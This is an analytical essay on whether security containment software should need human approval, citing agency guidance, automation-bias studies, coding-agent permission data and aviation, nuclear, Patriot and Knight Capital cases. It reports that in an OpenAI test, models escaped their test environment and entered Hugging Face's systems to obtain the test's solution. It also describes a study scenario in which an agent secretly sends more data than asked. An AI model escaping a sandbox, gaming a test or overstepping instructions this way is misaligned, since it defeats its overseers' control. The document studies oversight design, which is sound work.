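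The document's recommendations on containment contain no approval gate, although one trade article, AI CERTs' *How autonomous incident response playbooks slash breach time*, claims that it "prescribes approval gates, simulation tests, and audit logs for every workflow". Nelson and colleagues do mention management approval, but for notifying police and regulators. They also write that an organisation's leaders "may have" authority over high-impact actions such as shutting down critical services, which describes a common arrangement without requiring it. A company may have good reasons to require approval, but this document doesn't oblige it to.

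Nelson and colleagues describe one case in which a response team should seek permission to delay containment rather than to carry it out. Some organisations delay containment so they can steer an attacker into a sandbox, a closed environment where they can watch the attacker and collect evidence. The team should first discuss this with the legal department, because the attacker might use the time to compromise other systems.

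Guidance on AI agents is stricter. The Australian Signals Directorate and agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom wrote joint guidance in 2026. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* advises organisations to use agents only for low-risk tasks. It calls for human approval wherever errors would have serious consequences, such as in system resets, outgoing network traffic and the deletion of critical records. The system's designers or operators must decide which actions need approval, so that an agent can't classify its own action as harmless. When a situation is uncertain, the agent should stop and refer it to a person.

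This advice has the same drawback for containment software as any default denial, because the file server stays connected until the manager wakes up. The six agencies don't discuss agents whose task is to stop an attacker.

Their guidance also deals mainly with agents built on large language models. Microsoft's attack disruption uses a mixture of decision trees, neural networks, small language models and other methods, so the guidance may not cover much of it. The same isolation could then need approval only when an agent, rather than a conventional detector, proposes it. That distinction makes some sense because planted text can manipulate an agent, but the Singapore office would lose access to its files in either case.

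In guidance on AI for cyber defence dated 27 May, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) recommends human approval for "high impact or state-changing actions". It would limit autonomous actions to those that are narrow in scope, reversible and approved beforehand. Read alone, the first recommendation would require approval even to block a single address, because all containment changes the state of something. The two recommendations are consistent only if approval given beforehand counts as human approval. The agency expects AI to run several responses at machine speed during simultaneous incidents, while people oversee the high-impact decisions.

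The agency addressed the subject again on 24 July, after an OpenAI test of its models' hacking abilities went further than planned. The models exploited an unknown software flaw to escape the test environment, then entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for AI researchers, to get the test's solution. OpenAI had deliberately left off the safeguards it uses in normal deployment.

In its notice on the test, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) called agents a potential "force multiplier" for defenders. It also advised organisations to require approval for higher-risk actions, keep the means to reverse actions and halt agents, and extend autonomy only as confidence in the system grows. The test supports both the use of agents and these precautions, because it is evidence that attacks may soon outpace human defenders and that a capable agent may exceed its limits. A containment agent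 that exceeded its limits would already have permission to disable accounts and disconnect machines.

### Approval given in advance

The guidance recommends human approval where a mistake could do serious harm, but delay can often do serious harm in the same places. The file server is valuable to an intruder for the same reason that it is valuable to the Singapore office. If the company follows the guidance and telephones the manager, the intruder may reach a second machine before she answers.

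Pre-authorisation is meant to satisfy both demands by having a person decide in advance. During working hours, the manager can meet the people who depend on the server, ask what would happen if it went offline at night, and decide what the software may do and on what evidence. When an alert comes at night, the software can act without waking anyone, and a named person has already approved that kind of action.

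The approval has to be specific to be of much use. *Automated Response Playbook Criteria*, a sample set of written rules for a security team, lists conditions for blocking an address. The triggers include a match with a reliable list of hostile addresses and suspicious traffic to the address from several internal machines. The software may not block addresses on the company's list of exceptions or those of critical partners, and it needs human approval if the address belongs to a business-critical service. It must also record in the case file that it is attempting the block and why.

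The company might write this rule for the file server. Between 7 p.m. and 7 a.m., the software may stop the server from opening connections to other machines for one hour if the detector reports mass changes to files and a second source indicates an intruder. It must check the maintenance calendar first and call the manager and her deputy as soon as it acts. It may block connections only once a night, and it may not isolate the server completely without approval.

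The one-hour limit stops a temporary measure from lasting all night, but an intruder could resume when the hour ends if neither the manager nor her deputy has answered. The company could allow an extension while the evidence of an intruder persists, but the disruption would last longer if that evidence is wrong.

It is less clear whether a company can go further and pre-authorise complete isolation. The six agencies want no high-impact action "without prior human approval", but they don't specify whether approving a whole class of actions is enough. The Australian guidance of 27 May allows advance approval of narrow, reversible actions, but isolating a production server is both reversible and high-impact. Ghanem's condition, a tested automatic restoration, seems the most practical answer. It lets the system act without waiting for the manager, which could give an intruder unlimited time,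 and it limits how long a mistake can last.

Ghanem also considers actions that are too dangerous to approve in advance and too urgent to wait for a person. He would not let the machine take them. The company then accepts that some attacks will succeed, and it has to limit the damage in other ways, such as backups.

Pre-authorisation means deciding before the details of a particular case are known. On Tuesday, the manager can't know that a colleague will start an urgent file transfer on Friday night, and the calendar helps only if the colleague uses it. The rules also become outdated. A server that held old brochures in spring may be processing customers' orders by autumn, but the software will still treat it as unimportant. An expiry date on each permission would force somebody to review it.

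Security teams will face pressure to loosen the rules as alerts multiply. Ghanem argues that a company should handle the volume by approving more actions in advance, because people who must approve more requests in the same time will examine each one less closely. He wants every such change made by a person who is accountable for the results, with a record of who made it. Otherwise, the software's authority could grow through many small changes to its settings that nobody recognized as decisions about authority.

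Alerts that don't meet the conditions still go to the manager. These tend to be the hardest to judge, because the software has already handled the clear cases.

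## How well people decide at an approval prompt

Decades of experiments give reasons to doubt that the manager will decide these hard alerts better than the software would, although the company accepts a delay because it expects her to. People who work with a usually reliable machine tend to rely on it too much, which is called automation bias. The manager makes an error of commission if she approves isolating a clean server because the software proposed it, and an error of omission if she overlooks an intrusion because the software raised no alert.

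### Following the machine

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick measured both errors in an experiment published in 1999. Eighty students flew a simple simulated aircraft, using a joystick to follow a moving target while watching a map and a set of gauges. Half of them also had a computer aid that announced events and told them which button to press. Skitka explains in *Automation*, a report to NASA, that these students knew the aid could be wrong and the gauges were always right.

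The aid missed six of 100 events and gave wrong instructions on another six. Students with the aid overlooked 41 per cent of the events it missed, while students without it overlooked 3 per cent of the same events. Students with the aid also followed 65 per cent of its wrong instructions, although their instruments showed correct information, and almost a quarter of these students followed all six.

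The aid still improved the result, from 84 correct responses to 89. But a student who always followed the aid would have scored 88, so the students' own checking added only one correct response.

The participants were students doing a dull task for course credit, and professionals might be expected to do better. Aviation Today's *safety in avionics blindly following the computer* (2000) describes a simulator trial in which virtually all the pilots shut down an engine after a false fire message. The researchers had reminded them beforehand of five other signs of an engine fire. Afterwards, the same pilots wrote that the message alone was not enough to diagnose one. (US Patriot crews who shot down allied aircraft in 2003 had likewise learned to trust their system's software.)

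According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the size of the bias seems to depend on the task, the interface and whether people have to answer for their decisions. The 65 per cent figure from the flight task is therefore a poor guide to how often a security manager would approve a wrong proposal.

A more recent experiment is closer to her situation because it gave people questions a model was unsure about. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), people answered 122 such questions with the model's suggestions in view. They adopted the suggestion 77 per cent of the time when the model was right and 61 per cent when it was wrong, so they could tell good suggestions from bad ones, but not well. Seeing the suggestions raised their accuracy over unaided work by 17 percentage points on the questions the model got right and did not change it significantly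 on the others.

### Security analysts and a machine's verdict

The best evidence on security staff comes from the Microsoft trial of 167 analysts, in which those with an AI assistant found more threats per minute. *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025) also reports what those analysts did when the assistant was wrong. Each analyst judged a queue of 25 emails that Microsoft employees had reported as suspicious. The assistant had classified every email in the collection correctly, so Bono planted errors by switching some of its verdicts and explanations. Every queue contained one harmless email labeled malicious and one malicious email labeled harmless.

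One group of 56 analysts saw the assistant's verdicts and knew roughly how often the assistant was right. A control group of 52 worked without AI. The table shows how often each group's verdicts matched the assistant's.

| Assistant's verdict | Analysts who saw it | Control group |
|---|---|---|
| "Malicious", correct | 88% | 82% |
| "Malicious", wrong | 54% | 48% |
| "Harmless", correct | 86% | 65% |
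| "Harmless", wrong | 46% | 17% |

The two groups differed significantly only on emails that the assistant called harmless. Seeing a wrong "harmless" verdict nearly tripled the share of analysts who missed a malicious email. Seeing a wrong "malicious" verdict made no clear difference, and Bono concludes that the analysts were not accepting these verdicts without scrutiny.

An approval prompt for containment shows the manager a "malicious" verdict, so this result is reassuring about automation bias. However, about half the analysts in both groups called the harmless email malicious, which casts doubt on how useful her review would be. If she did no better, the 2.5-minute break-even wait calculated earlier would shrink to about 70 seconds. The trial's scoring may have made the analysts too suspicious, since they earned four points for recognising a malicious email and one for recognising a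 harmless one. A manager who has to explain an outage to the Singapore office has an incentive to lean towards "harmless" instead.

Analysts in the trial made more errors of omission when they saw the machine's verdict first. Ghanem writes the probability that an error escapes two checks as the product of their miss rates plus their covariance, which is positive when both tend to fail on the same cases. He argues that a person who reads the machine's verdict before forming a view is no longer independent of it. If the assistant missed 20 of every 100 malicious emails, then at the trial's rates analysts would let through about 3 of those 20 without seeing its verdicts and about 9 after seeing them.

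Bono recommends that analysts skip the emails the assistant calls harmless, because they mostly agree with it anyway. On his figures, that is right if the assistant misses almost nothing. If it misses 20 in 100, however, analysts who review only the flagged emails catch about 70 of the 100 malicious ones, while analysts who review everything catch about 81. The extra 11 are expensive. In a queue of 25, the 20 emails marked harmless took about 36 of the 50 minutes. (Bono's table gives the time per email in seconds, but its totals only make sense in minutes.)

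Security staff seem to share this concern. In *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026), practitioners ranked over-reliance on language models as a greater concern than the models' tendency to invent facts. One said, "We went from chasing ghosts to missed attacks." The paper calls for experiments with junior and senior analysts under time pressure. Bono's analysts had an incentive to hurry, but no intruder was spreading while they read. Nobody seems to have run a comparable trial on approving containment.

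### Prompts that people stop reading

Each analyst in Bono's trial made only 25 decisions. People who answer similar requests all day respond less and less to each one, which psychologists call habituation. Their vigilance, the ability to keep watching for something rare, also declines.

Coding agents provide the most data on approval decisions because they ask permission often. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accepted 93 per cent of permission prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) put the figure at 97 per cent by August. The same users rejected 39 per cent of the plans that the agent presented before starting work.

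A 97 per cent approval rate may be sensible, since most commands are harmless. To test whether users were paying attention, Anthropic's research vendor hired 1,053 testers for what they understood to be a coding study. At some point in each session, the vendor replaced one prompt with a clearly dangerous command that anyone should refuse. Only 143 testers (13.6 per cent) refused it. About 17 per cent refused when the command came early in the session, compared with about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts.

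These testers worked in a practice environment with nothing of their own at risk, so they may have been more careless than people protecting their own files. The decline over a session could also partly reflect which testers remained, if those who approved quickly were more likely to reach 50 prompts. Anthropic was also arguing for replacing most prompts with an automatic check, which blocked 89 per cent of the same commands.

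People whose only task is to review requests do much better than Anthropic's testers, who were busy with something else and had no reason to expect danger. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gave volunteers 12 requests each, half of them unsafe. With an ordinary prompt, the volunteers refused 45 per cent of the unsafe ones.

The manager could resemble either group. If her phone rings once a month, she will probably read the alert. If it rings ten times a day with false alarms, she may stop reading, but she would probably make the opposite mistake from Anthropic's testers, learning to reject rather than approve.

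Many users eventually stop the prompts from appearing. Anthropic found that 62 per cent had used a mode that skips all permission checks or told the agent not to ask again about shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging people's files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the user had turned on automatic approval. In 31, the prompt showed a command but didn't make clear what it would do to the files.

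*Let the Agent Do It?* advises designers not to treat repeated approvals as a lasting preference, because they may only reflect fatigue. The same caution applies to pre-authorisation. Before a company lets its software isolate laptops automatically because a manager approved the last 200 requests, it should check whether she read them.

### Regaining an understanding of the situation

Even a careful reviewer needs time to work out what is happening. Researchers have measured this delay best in cars that drive themselves until they ask the driver to take over. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang et al., 2019) combined 129 studies and found an average response time of about 2.7 seconds. Drivers responded faster in urgent situations and more slowly when they were holding a phone or looking away from the road. When Eriksson and Stanton (2017) asked 26 drivers to take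 over with no emergency, the drivers took about 2 to 26 seconds.

Drivers can take the wheel faster than they can understand the traffic around them. Lu, Coster and de Winter (2017) showed 34 people motorway video clips lasting 1 to 20 seconds, then asked them to reconstruct the scene. Their placement of the other cars stopped improving after 7 to 12 seconds, but their judgement of the cars' speeds was still improving at 20 seconds. In a simulator study by Merat and colleagues (2014), drivers needed 35 to 40 seconds to steer steadily again.

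A security decision takes longer than a driver's. The driver is already awake and in the car, and can see most of what she needs to know through the windscreen. The manager has to reconstruct the past few hours from logs on different systems, and an intruder may have altered some of those logs. The deciding fact may not be in any log, so she may also have to wake a colleague.

Bono's analysts needed about two minutes per email, even with all the evidence for each one already in a folder. The manager also has to wake up, and sleep inertia, the grogginess after waking, can impair judgement for half an hour or more, which would be most of her 39 minutes.

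If the company pressed the approver to answer within three minutes, she could probably do it, just as a driver can grab the wheel in three seconds. But her approval would come before she understood the incident. If the log recorded only when she answered, the faster approval would look like an improvement.

### Consent and exception

Aviation researchers distinguish two ways of supervising automation. Under management by consent, the machine acts only after a person agrees, as in the "approve first" arrangement. Under management by exception, it acts unless a person objects.

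Under management by consent, the manager's workload grows with the number of proposed actions, and if she is overloaded, actions wait or she approves them unread. Under management by exception, she can ignore the actions she agrees with, but she has to keep watching to notice the others. Nothing forces her to look at a mistake, so she is likely to miss it, as Skitka's students missed the events the aid did not announce.

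*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* reports the nearest recent test, in which 113 participants without a software background supervised an AI assistant through a simulated day. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions went beyond what participants had asked for, such as reading their bank transactions. One group was asked to approve every action. A second group was asked to approve only ten, because a model let eight harmless actions through. A third group set rules in advance for whether to allow, forbid or be asked about each type of action.

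| Arrangement | Prompts per person | Total time | Excessive actions blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve every action | 18 | 142 seconds | 60% |
| Model filters the prompts | 10 | 120 seconds | 54% |
| Rules set in advance | 10.9 | 129 seconds | 40% |

Filtering out eight prompts saved 22 seconds on average but didn't make people more careful with the remaining ten. The model had referred all seven excessive actions to a person, so every failure in that group was a person's approval. People who set rules did worst because they chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, then approved two thirds of the excessive actions they were asked about. It is unclear why they approved more than the other groups. Some of them also joined after random assignment had ended, which weakens the comparison.

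A two-minute session is too short to test habituation, and none of the three arrangements was pure management by exception. Usage data gives a better picture. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run with full automatic approval in about 20 per cent of them, rising to over 40 per cent by 750 sessions. Interruptions also rose over that range, from 5 per cent to about 9 per cent of turns (the stretches of work between a user's messages).

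Experienced users seem to move from approving each action towards stepping in only when needed, and Anthropic takes their extra interruptions as a sign that they are still watching. That is plausible, although the data doesn't show how many harmful actions users failed to interrupt. In 17 per cent of interruptions, the user complained that the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much.

A programmer who lets an agent run can glance at the screen, stop the agent, and usually recover an earlier version of a file. The manager could supervise containment this way only during office hours.

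### What people know that the software doesn't

Asking a person is worthwhile only if they can add something the software lacks, and some evidence suggests that people often can. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026), based on researchers' work inside a security operations centre, found that the final decision on an alert depended on local knowledge of the organisation. The researchers built an AI tool that gathered evidence and drafted reports but left the decision to the analysts. In Anthropic's usage data, the most common reason people interrupted the agent was to supply missing technical context or corrections (32 per cent).

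In an earlier test on 52 real cases where an agent had done more than the user wanted, Anthropic's automatic check missed 17 per cent. In most of the misses, it recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented, a question the user could have answered at once. Anthropic said the check was no substitute for careful human review of high-stakes systems, and in August it again said that people should review changes to such systems themselves. Simon Willison, a software developer, accepts that constant prompts don't make people safe, but points out that the check still let through 11 per cent of the dangerous commands in the August experiment.

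A person's knowledge helps only if the prompt shows them where it applies. Hossain and colleagues compared four prompts, testing each with 20 people. In one scenario, a user tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent secretly builds a file from the full invoices and asks to send it. Nothing looks wrong in an ordinary prompt, because the auditor is an approved recipient.

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time |
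|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55% | 92% | 16 seconds |
| Exact details of the action | 43% | 90% | 23 seconds |
| Also the user's instructions and a full log | 33% | 88% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, with the consequence stated and linked to the evidence | 24% | 86% | 33 seconds |

Better evidence more than halved the unsafe approvals and added 17 seconds to each decision, which is trivial compared with a 39-minute wait. Organising the facts may not help more than just showing them, since the difference between the last two prompts could be due to chance. The manager's alert could include a sentence such as "Isolating this server will cut off 60 people in Singapore", and link to the renamed files and the maintenance calendar.

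An explanation of the software's reasoning may be less useful. According to research reviewed in *Trusting the Tool* (2026), explanations can make people rely on a machine more, but they reduce over-reliance when checking the answer is easy compared with solving the problem alone. Asking people to decide before they see the machine's recommendation also reduces over-reliance. This is hard to do for containment, because a request to isolate a server already reveals the recommendation. The software could instead send the evidence first and ask the manager whether she recognises the activity.

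The prompt should also offer more than "approve" and "reject". *Let the Agent Do It?* recommends letting users distinguish between refusing one action and ruling out a whole approach. If the manager rejects the isolation, the prompt should let her say whether she thinks the alert is false or only wants a gentler measure.

### Test cases and second reviewers

A company can measure its reviewers' accuracy by planting cases with known answers, as Anthropic's vendor did with its testers and as Ghanem proposes for security work. Planted cases may also improve performance. Wolfe and colleagues (2007), in *Low target prevalence is a stubborn source of errors in visual search tasks*, found that people miss far more targets when targets are rare. Several remedies failed, but short practice periods with many targets and full feedback helped people keep finding targets when they became rare again.

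The practice made people readier to report a target without making them better at telling targets from harmless objects, so it would probably also increase false alarms. A manager who practised on many wrongful isolations might similarly become too quick to reject justified ones. The company should therefore include both kinds in the exercises and run them during the day so that they don't wake her.

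Adding a second reviewer may not reduce errors. In another of Skitka's experiments, 48 students flew the simulator alone and 48 pairs flew it together, and the pairs made about as many errors of both kinds as the students flying alone. Putting the word "Verify" beside each instruction didn't help either. Students who had learned about automation bias beforehand followed 2.6 of the six wrong instructions on average, compared with 3.8 for those with ordinary training, but they missed just as many unannounced events.

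A person may also add little as a second check on software. In Anthropic's experiment, the automatic check missed 116 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, and the testers refused only six of those. Using both checks would have raised the share blocked from 89.0 to 89.6 per cent. Careful reviewers would surely add more, but the testers did worse on the commands the software missed than on the rest. Ghanem's covariance measures this overlap.

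A second reviewer is more likely to help if she knows something the first doesn't. Another security manager would read the same alert and might draw the same wrong conclusion. Someone already at work in the Singapore office could say whether her team is moving the files.

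## Human and automatic authority in aviation, nuclear power, air defence and trading

Reactor operators, pilots and missile crews also have to judge a machine's output quickly, often with less time than the security manager has. Their fields have rules about who acts first and who may override, many of them written or tightened after an accident.

### Three Mile Island

A reactor's protection system can shut the reactor down without human approval. At the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania on 28 March 1979, the pumps that fed water to the steam generators stopped. Eight seconds later, the protection system dropped control rods into the core, which ended the chain reaction. The fuel still gave off about 6 per cent of its earlier heat, so it needed cooling.

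In the Three Mile Island accident, a relief valve opened to reduce the pressure and then stuck open, letting coolant escape. Two minutes into the accident, two emergency pumps started automatically and added about 1,000 gallons of water a minute. About two and a half minutes after that, an operator switched one pump off and cut the other to less than 100 gallons a minute. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island found that the core would have escaped damage if the operators had not reduced the flow, even with the valve stuck open.

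Instead, part of the core melted. The *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident* from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) describes the radioactive releases as small, with no detectable effects on health. The President's Commission put the cost at between $1 billion and $1.86 billion if the owners could repair the plant, and much more if they couldn't.

A light on the panel showed that the system had sent the valve a signal to close, and the operators took it to mean that the valve had closed. A gauge showed the water level rising, because steam forming in the core was pushing water up into the tank it measured. The operators had been trained never to let the system fill completely, so they reduced the flow of water into it. Meanwhile, more than 100 alarms went off, and the printer that recorded them fell over an hour and a half behind.

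Operators at another plant, Davis-Besse, had made the same mistake in 1977. Their reactor was running at only 9 per cent of full power, and no serious harm followed. The manufacturer and the NRC both investigated, but neither told other plants what the operators should have done.

After Three Mile Island, the NRC instructed plant owners to make sure operators do not override automatic safety systems unless letting them run would make the plant unsafe. A threat to the reactor vessel, for example, would justify stopping the emergency pumps.

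### How long a reactor must manage without people

Designers also assume that operators will take no action at first. The UK's nuclear regulator, ONR, expects automatic systems to keep a plant safe for about 30 minutes without human action (*Early initiation of safety systems*, 2024). Western European regulators also use 30 minutes. The International Atomic Energy Agency suggests 30 minutes for actions in the control room and 60 for those elsewhere in the plant.

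The US standard, ANSI/ANS-58.8, gives shorter times that depend on how rare the event is. *A Study of Time Response for Safety-Related Operator Actions* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2014) lists the figures from the 1994 edition, where *n* is the number of separate steps the operator must take.

| Expected frequency at one reactor | Minutes to diagnose | Minutes to act | Total for one step |
|---|---|---|---|
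| At least once in 10 years | 5 | 1 + *n* | 7 |
| Once in 10 to 100 years | 10 | 3 + *n* | 14 |
| Once in 100 to 1 million years | 20 | 5 + *n* | 26 |

The times come from simulator exercises, and crews should meet them in about 95 per cent of cases. Lee and colleagues, who work for a Korean engineering company, consider Korea's uniform 30-minute assumption too cautious. For one kind of pipe break, the NRC let the designers of a US plant count on operators to act after 10 minutes, while the assumption for the Korean plants modelled on it is 30 minutes.

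The US figures may be less reliable than they appear. In 1995 the NRC's advisory committee opposed relying on the standard because nobody had made its technical basis available for review. The current edition, the American Nuclear Society's *Time Response Criteria for Manual Actions at Nuclear Power Plants* (2024), covers methods for calculating and validating the time needed for manual actions.

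NRC's *Item B-17* records that the agency considered a general time rule of its own and decided against one. The NRC's analysis assumed that trained operators fail once in 100 attempts during the stressful early period and once in 1,000 later, compared with once in 10,000 for automatic controls, but the agency called the uncertainties very large. It eventually relied on better training, simulators and emergency procedures.

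Even so, a US plant can't simply replace an automatic safeguard with a person. NRC's *Information Notice No. 97-78* (1997) rules this out for the protection of safety limits and describes owners who had relied too much on their staff. At the Salem plant, a revised procedure gave operators 11.3 minutes to switch the emergency pumps to another water source. The owner had too little evidence that they could do it, and its simulator could not reproduce the hardest case, a valve failing to close.

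ONR explains that the 30-minute figure is a design principle, not the result of a study of how long operators need. It is based on the view that people are most likely to make mistakes just after something goes wrong. The principle mainly affects the equipment. A cooling tank, for example, has to hold enough water to last the first half hour without refilling.

ONR accepts shorter times for simple tasks. A crane driver who hears an alarm, for example, is already at the controls, and the right response is always to stop. A security analyst who is awake and watching one laptop is in a similar position, but a manager who has just woken to an alert about the file server is not.

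During the 30 minutes, ONR wants operators to be able to start a safety system early and to step in if one fails. They should not be able to switch off a system that is working correctly while the plant's sensors still show it is needed.

This arrangement is tolerable because an unnecessary activation usually does little harm. NRC's *Issue 8* describes a high rate of false or accidental emergency water injections at US plants in the 1970s. NRC's *IE Circular No. 78-05, Inadvertent Safety Injection During Cooldown* describes one at Salem that operators stopped within five minutes. The cold water caused thermal shock in the hot metal nozzles, but the supplier had said the nozzles could withstand 50 injections of even colder water.

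### Two orders over Überlingen

Airliners carry a collision-avoidance system called TCAS. If another aircraft comes too close, TCAS issues an instruction to climb or descend, and the pilots fly the manoeuvre themselves. The systems on the two aircraft coordinate, so one crew receives an instruction to climb and the other to descend.

On 1 July 2002, a Russian airliner and a cargo Boeing were on course to collide at 36,000 feet near Überlingen in southern Germany. TCAS, the automatic collision-avoidance system, issued an instruction to the Russian crew to climb. At almost the same moment, a Swiss air traffic controller told them to descend, according to AIN's *German collision was the first of the TCAS era* (2008). The controller repeated his order, and they obeyed it. The Boeing's crew followed TCAS and also descended. About half a minute later the aircraft collided. All 71 people on the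 two planes died, according to the official German investigation, the BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004).

The BFU concluded that the aircraft would have missed each other if both crews had followed TCAS. They would probably also have missed if neither had, because the Russian crew had descended more than 1,000 feet by the time of the collision and the Boeing would have stayed at its original height. The danger arose because the Russian crew followed the controller while the Boeing crew followed TCAS.

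*Case Study DHL 611 & Bashkirskie Avialinii 2937* (Albright, 2012) reports that US regulations at the time told pilots to follow TCAS, but those of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency for aviation, contained no such instruction. FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism* reports that the BFU found ICAO's rules ambiguous and that national regulators and manufacturers had interpreted them differently. It adds that the investigation criticised the Swiss air traffic service most widely, including for its training of controllers.

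Two Japan Airlines aircraft with 677 people on board had already nearly collided in January 2001, after a trainee controller contradicted TCAS. According to MiGFlug's *Überlingen*, Japan's report on the incident asked ICAO for a clear rule, but was published eleven days after the collision in Germany. In November 2003 ICAO gave TCAS orders precedence over a controller's instructions.

TCAS deserves priority partly because the system on each aircraft has access to the instructions given to the other crew. The controller could not see those instructions, so he could not coordinate his own with them. A controller may also be handling other traffic, but once two aircraft are seconds apart, avoiding the collision matters more than keeping to his plan.

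### The F-16's last-second recovery

A fighter pilot can fly a working aircraft into the ground after losing consciousness in a tight turn or concentrating too hard on a target. DefenceTalk reports 34 such crashes of US Air Force F-16s between 1992 and 2004, with 24 deaths.

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) compares the aircraft's predicted path with a digital map of the terrain. It takes over "at the last instant", in the words of the US Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL), and pulls the aircraft up. It then returns control to the pilot at a safe altitude. The pilot can override it throughout.

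Fighter Sweep describes a case in which a student pilot was diving at more than 600 knots while his instructor shouted at him to recover. The instructor was on his third call when the system pulled the aircraft up at 8,760 feet. Less than 30 seconds passed between loss of control and full recovery.

AFRL's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* gives 12 aircraft and 13 pilots, presumably because it counts one more incident. Both organisations developed the system, and neither figure shows how often it intervened unnecessarily, but a dozen recoveries close to the ground are good evidence that it works.

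Acting so late also makes the system more accurate, because a pilot who is flying low on purpose will usually have pulled up by the last instant, and one who hasn't is probably in trouble. The pilot has as long as possible to act, and the system can intervene without a response from someone who may be unconscious.

### Patriot in 2003

The Patriot is a US Army system that shoots down missiles and aircraft. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US Patriot units fired in 11 engagements. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) reports that nine of these destroyed Iraqi ballistic missiles and two destroyed allied aircraft, a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18. Three airmen died.

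The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) presents the British inquiry into the first loss. The Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait when Patriot's software classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. The Patriot crew sent an electronic request for identification and received no reply, probably because the Tornado's transponder had lost power without a cockpit warning. The crew fired in self-defence, as their rules allowed.

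The operators had about one minute to decide. The inquiry found that if they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. Their training had taught them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, but had not focused on recognising false alarms.

The software's criteria were also very broad, covering anti-radiation missiles from around the world rather than those Iraq was likely to have. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew had only a partial picture of the surrounding air traffic. They also lacked the codes for a second method of identification that all coalition aircraft used.

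A person therefore approved the launch, but had little information that the software lacked and was poorly prepared to question it. Hawley, who studied the incidents for the Army Research Laboratory, found that earlier tests had revealed problems with Patriot's classification of targets. The developers had not fully fixed these problems, and the crews' training did not include the warnings about them.

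The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Department of Defense, pointed to the number of friendly aircraft. Coalition aircraft made about 41,000 flights while Patriot units engaged nine enemy missiles, a ratio of more than 4,000 to one. Two mistaken engagements amount to about one in 20,000 flights, but they were 18 per cent of all engagements. Axelsson described the same base-rate problem in intrusion detection.

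Patriot's designers built it for heavy missile attacks, in which an automatic response made sense. The Defense Science Board found this approach poorly suited to airspace full of friendly aircraft and recommended more operator control. Hawley also wanted soldiers to make the final decision, but he called for more expert crews as well. Giving more authority to the crew that shot down the Tornado would have made little difference if they had still trusted the software without question.

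### Knight Capital and trading limits

On 1 August 2012, software at Knight Capital, a US stockbroking firm, sent orders on its own and nobody stopped it in time. CLMR's *SEC charges Knight Capital with violations of market access rule* explains that, because of a defect, the firm's order router could not detect when it had filled an order, so it kept sending more. The router made millions of unintended trades within 45 minutes, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital's massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013).

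By the time the orders stopped, Knight had unintentionally bought about $3.5 billion of shares in 80 companies. It had also sold about $3.15 billion of shares in 74 others, which it did not own and would have to buy back, according to Courthouse News's report on the regulator's order. The firm lost more than $460 million, or about $10 million a minute for 45 minutes.

Advisor.ca reports that an internal system at Knight sent staff 97 emails about the error before the market opened, but the messages were not designed as alerts and nobody acted on them. Once trading began, the router continued to send orders while technicians looked for the fault. Quimbee's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* notes that Knight's risk-monitoring tool could not stop orders automatically when the firm exceeded its limits.

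Most of the 45 minutes may therefore have been diagnosis time rather than stop latency, which begins only when someone decides to stop. A broker whose software is sending unexplained orders is usually better off stopping it before diagnosing the problem.

The US market access rule, which took effect in 2011, already required brokers with direct access to exchanges to have controls against erroneous orders, duplicate orders and orders that exceed preset credit and capital limits, as Mondaq explains. The SEC (2013), the US markets regulator, brought its first case under the rule against Knight, which paid $12 million to settle it. *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC*, by the law firm WilmerHale, advises brokers to have controls that halt a system when it behaves abnormally.

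A limit blocks orders once they pass a preset amount, without anyone having to notice a problem. A kill switch cancels a firm's open orders and blocks new ones on command, so it can stop trading that is still within the limits. Some exchanges also offer a kill switch, which helps if the firm has lost control of its own software. Neither a limit nor a kill switch would have removed the shares Knight had already bought. A halted broker can still lose money when prices move, so halting is only partly a safe state.

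### Why the fields chose different rules

The table compares the automatic actions in these cases with isolating the company's file server.

| Automatic action | Time available | Basis for detection | Harm if mistaken | Undoing it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency cooling | Minutes | Pressure and other physical measurements | Usually some wear and lost production | Operators stop the pumps |
| TCAS order | Under a minute | Position of the other aircraft | Usually a brief change of height | Pilots return to their old height |
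| F-16 recovery | A second or two | Flight path and a map of the terrain | An interrupted manoeuvre | The pilot takes control again |
| Patriot launch | About a minute for the Tornado | Flight path and a missing reply | Deaths of allied crew | Impossible |
| Trading halt | Seconds to minutes | Orders counted against preset limits | Lost business and exposure to price changes | The firm resumes trading |
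| Isolating the file server | Seconds to days | Behaviour that may have an innocent cause | The Singapore office loses its files | Someone reconnects it, but lost work may stay lost |

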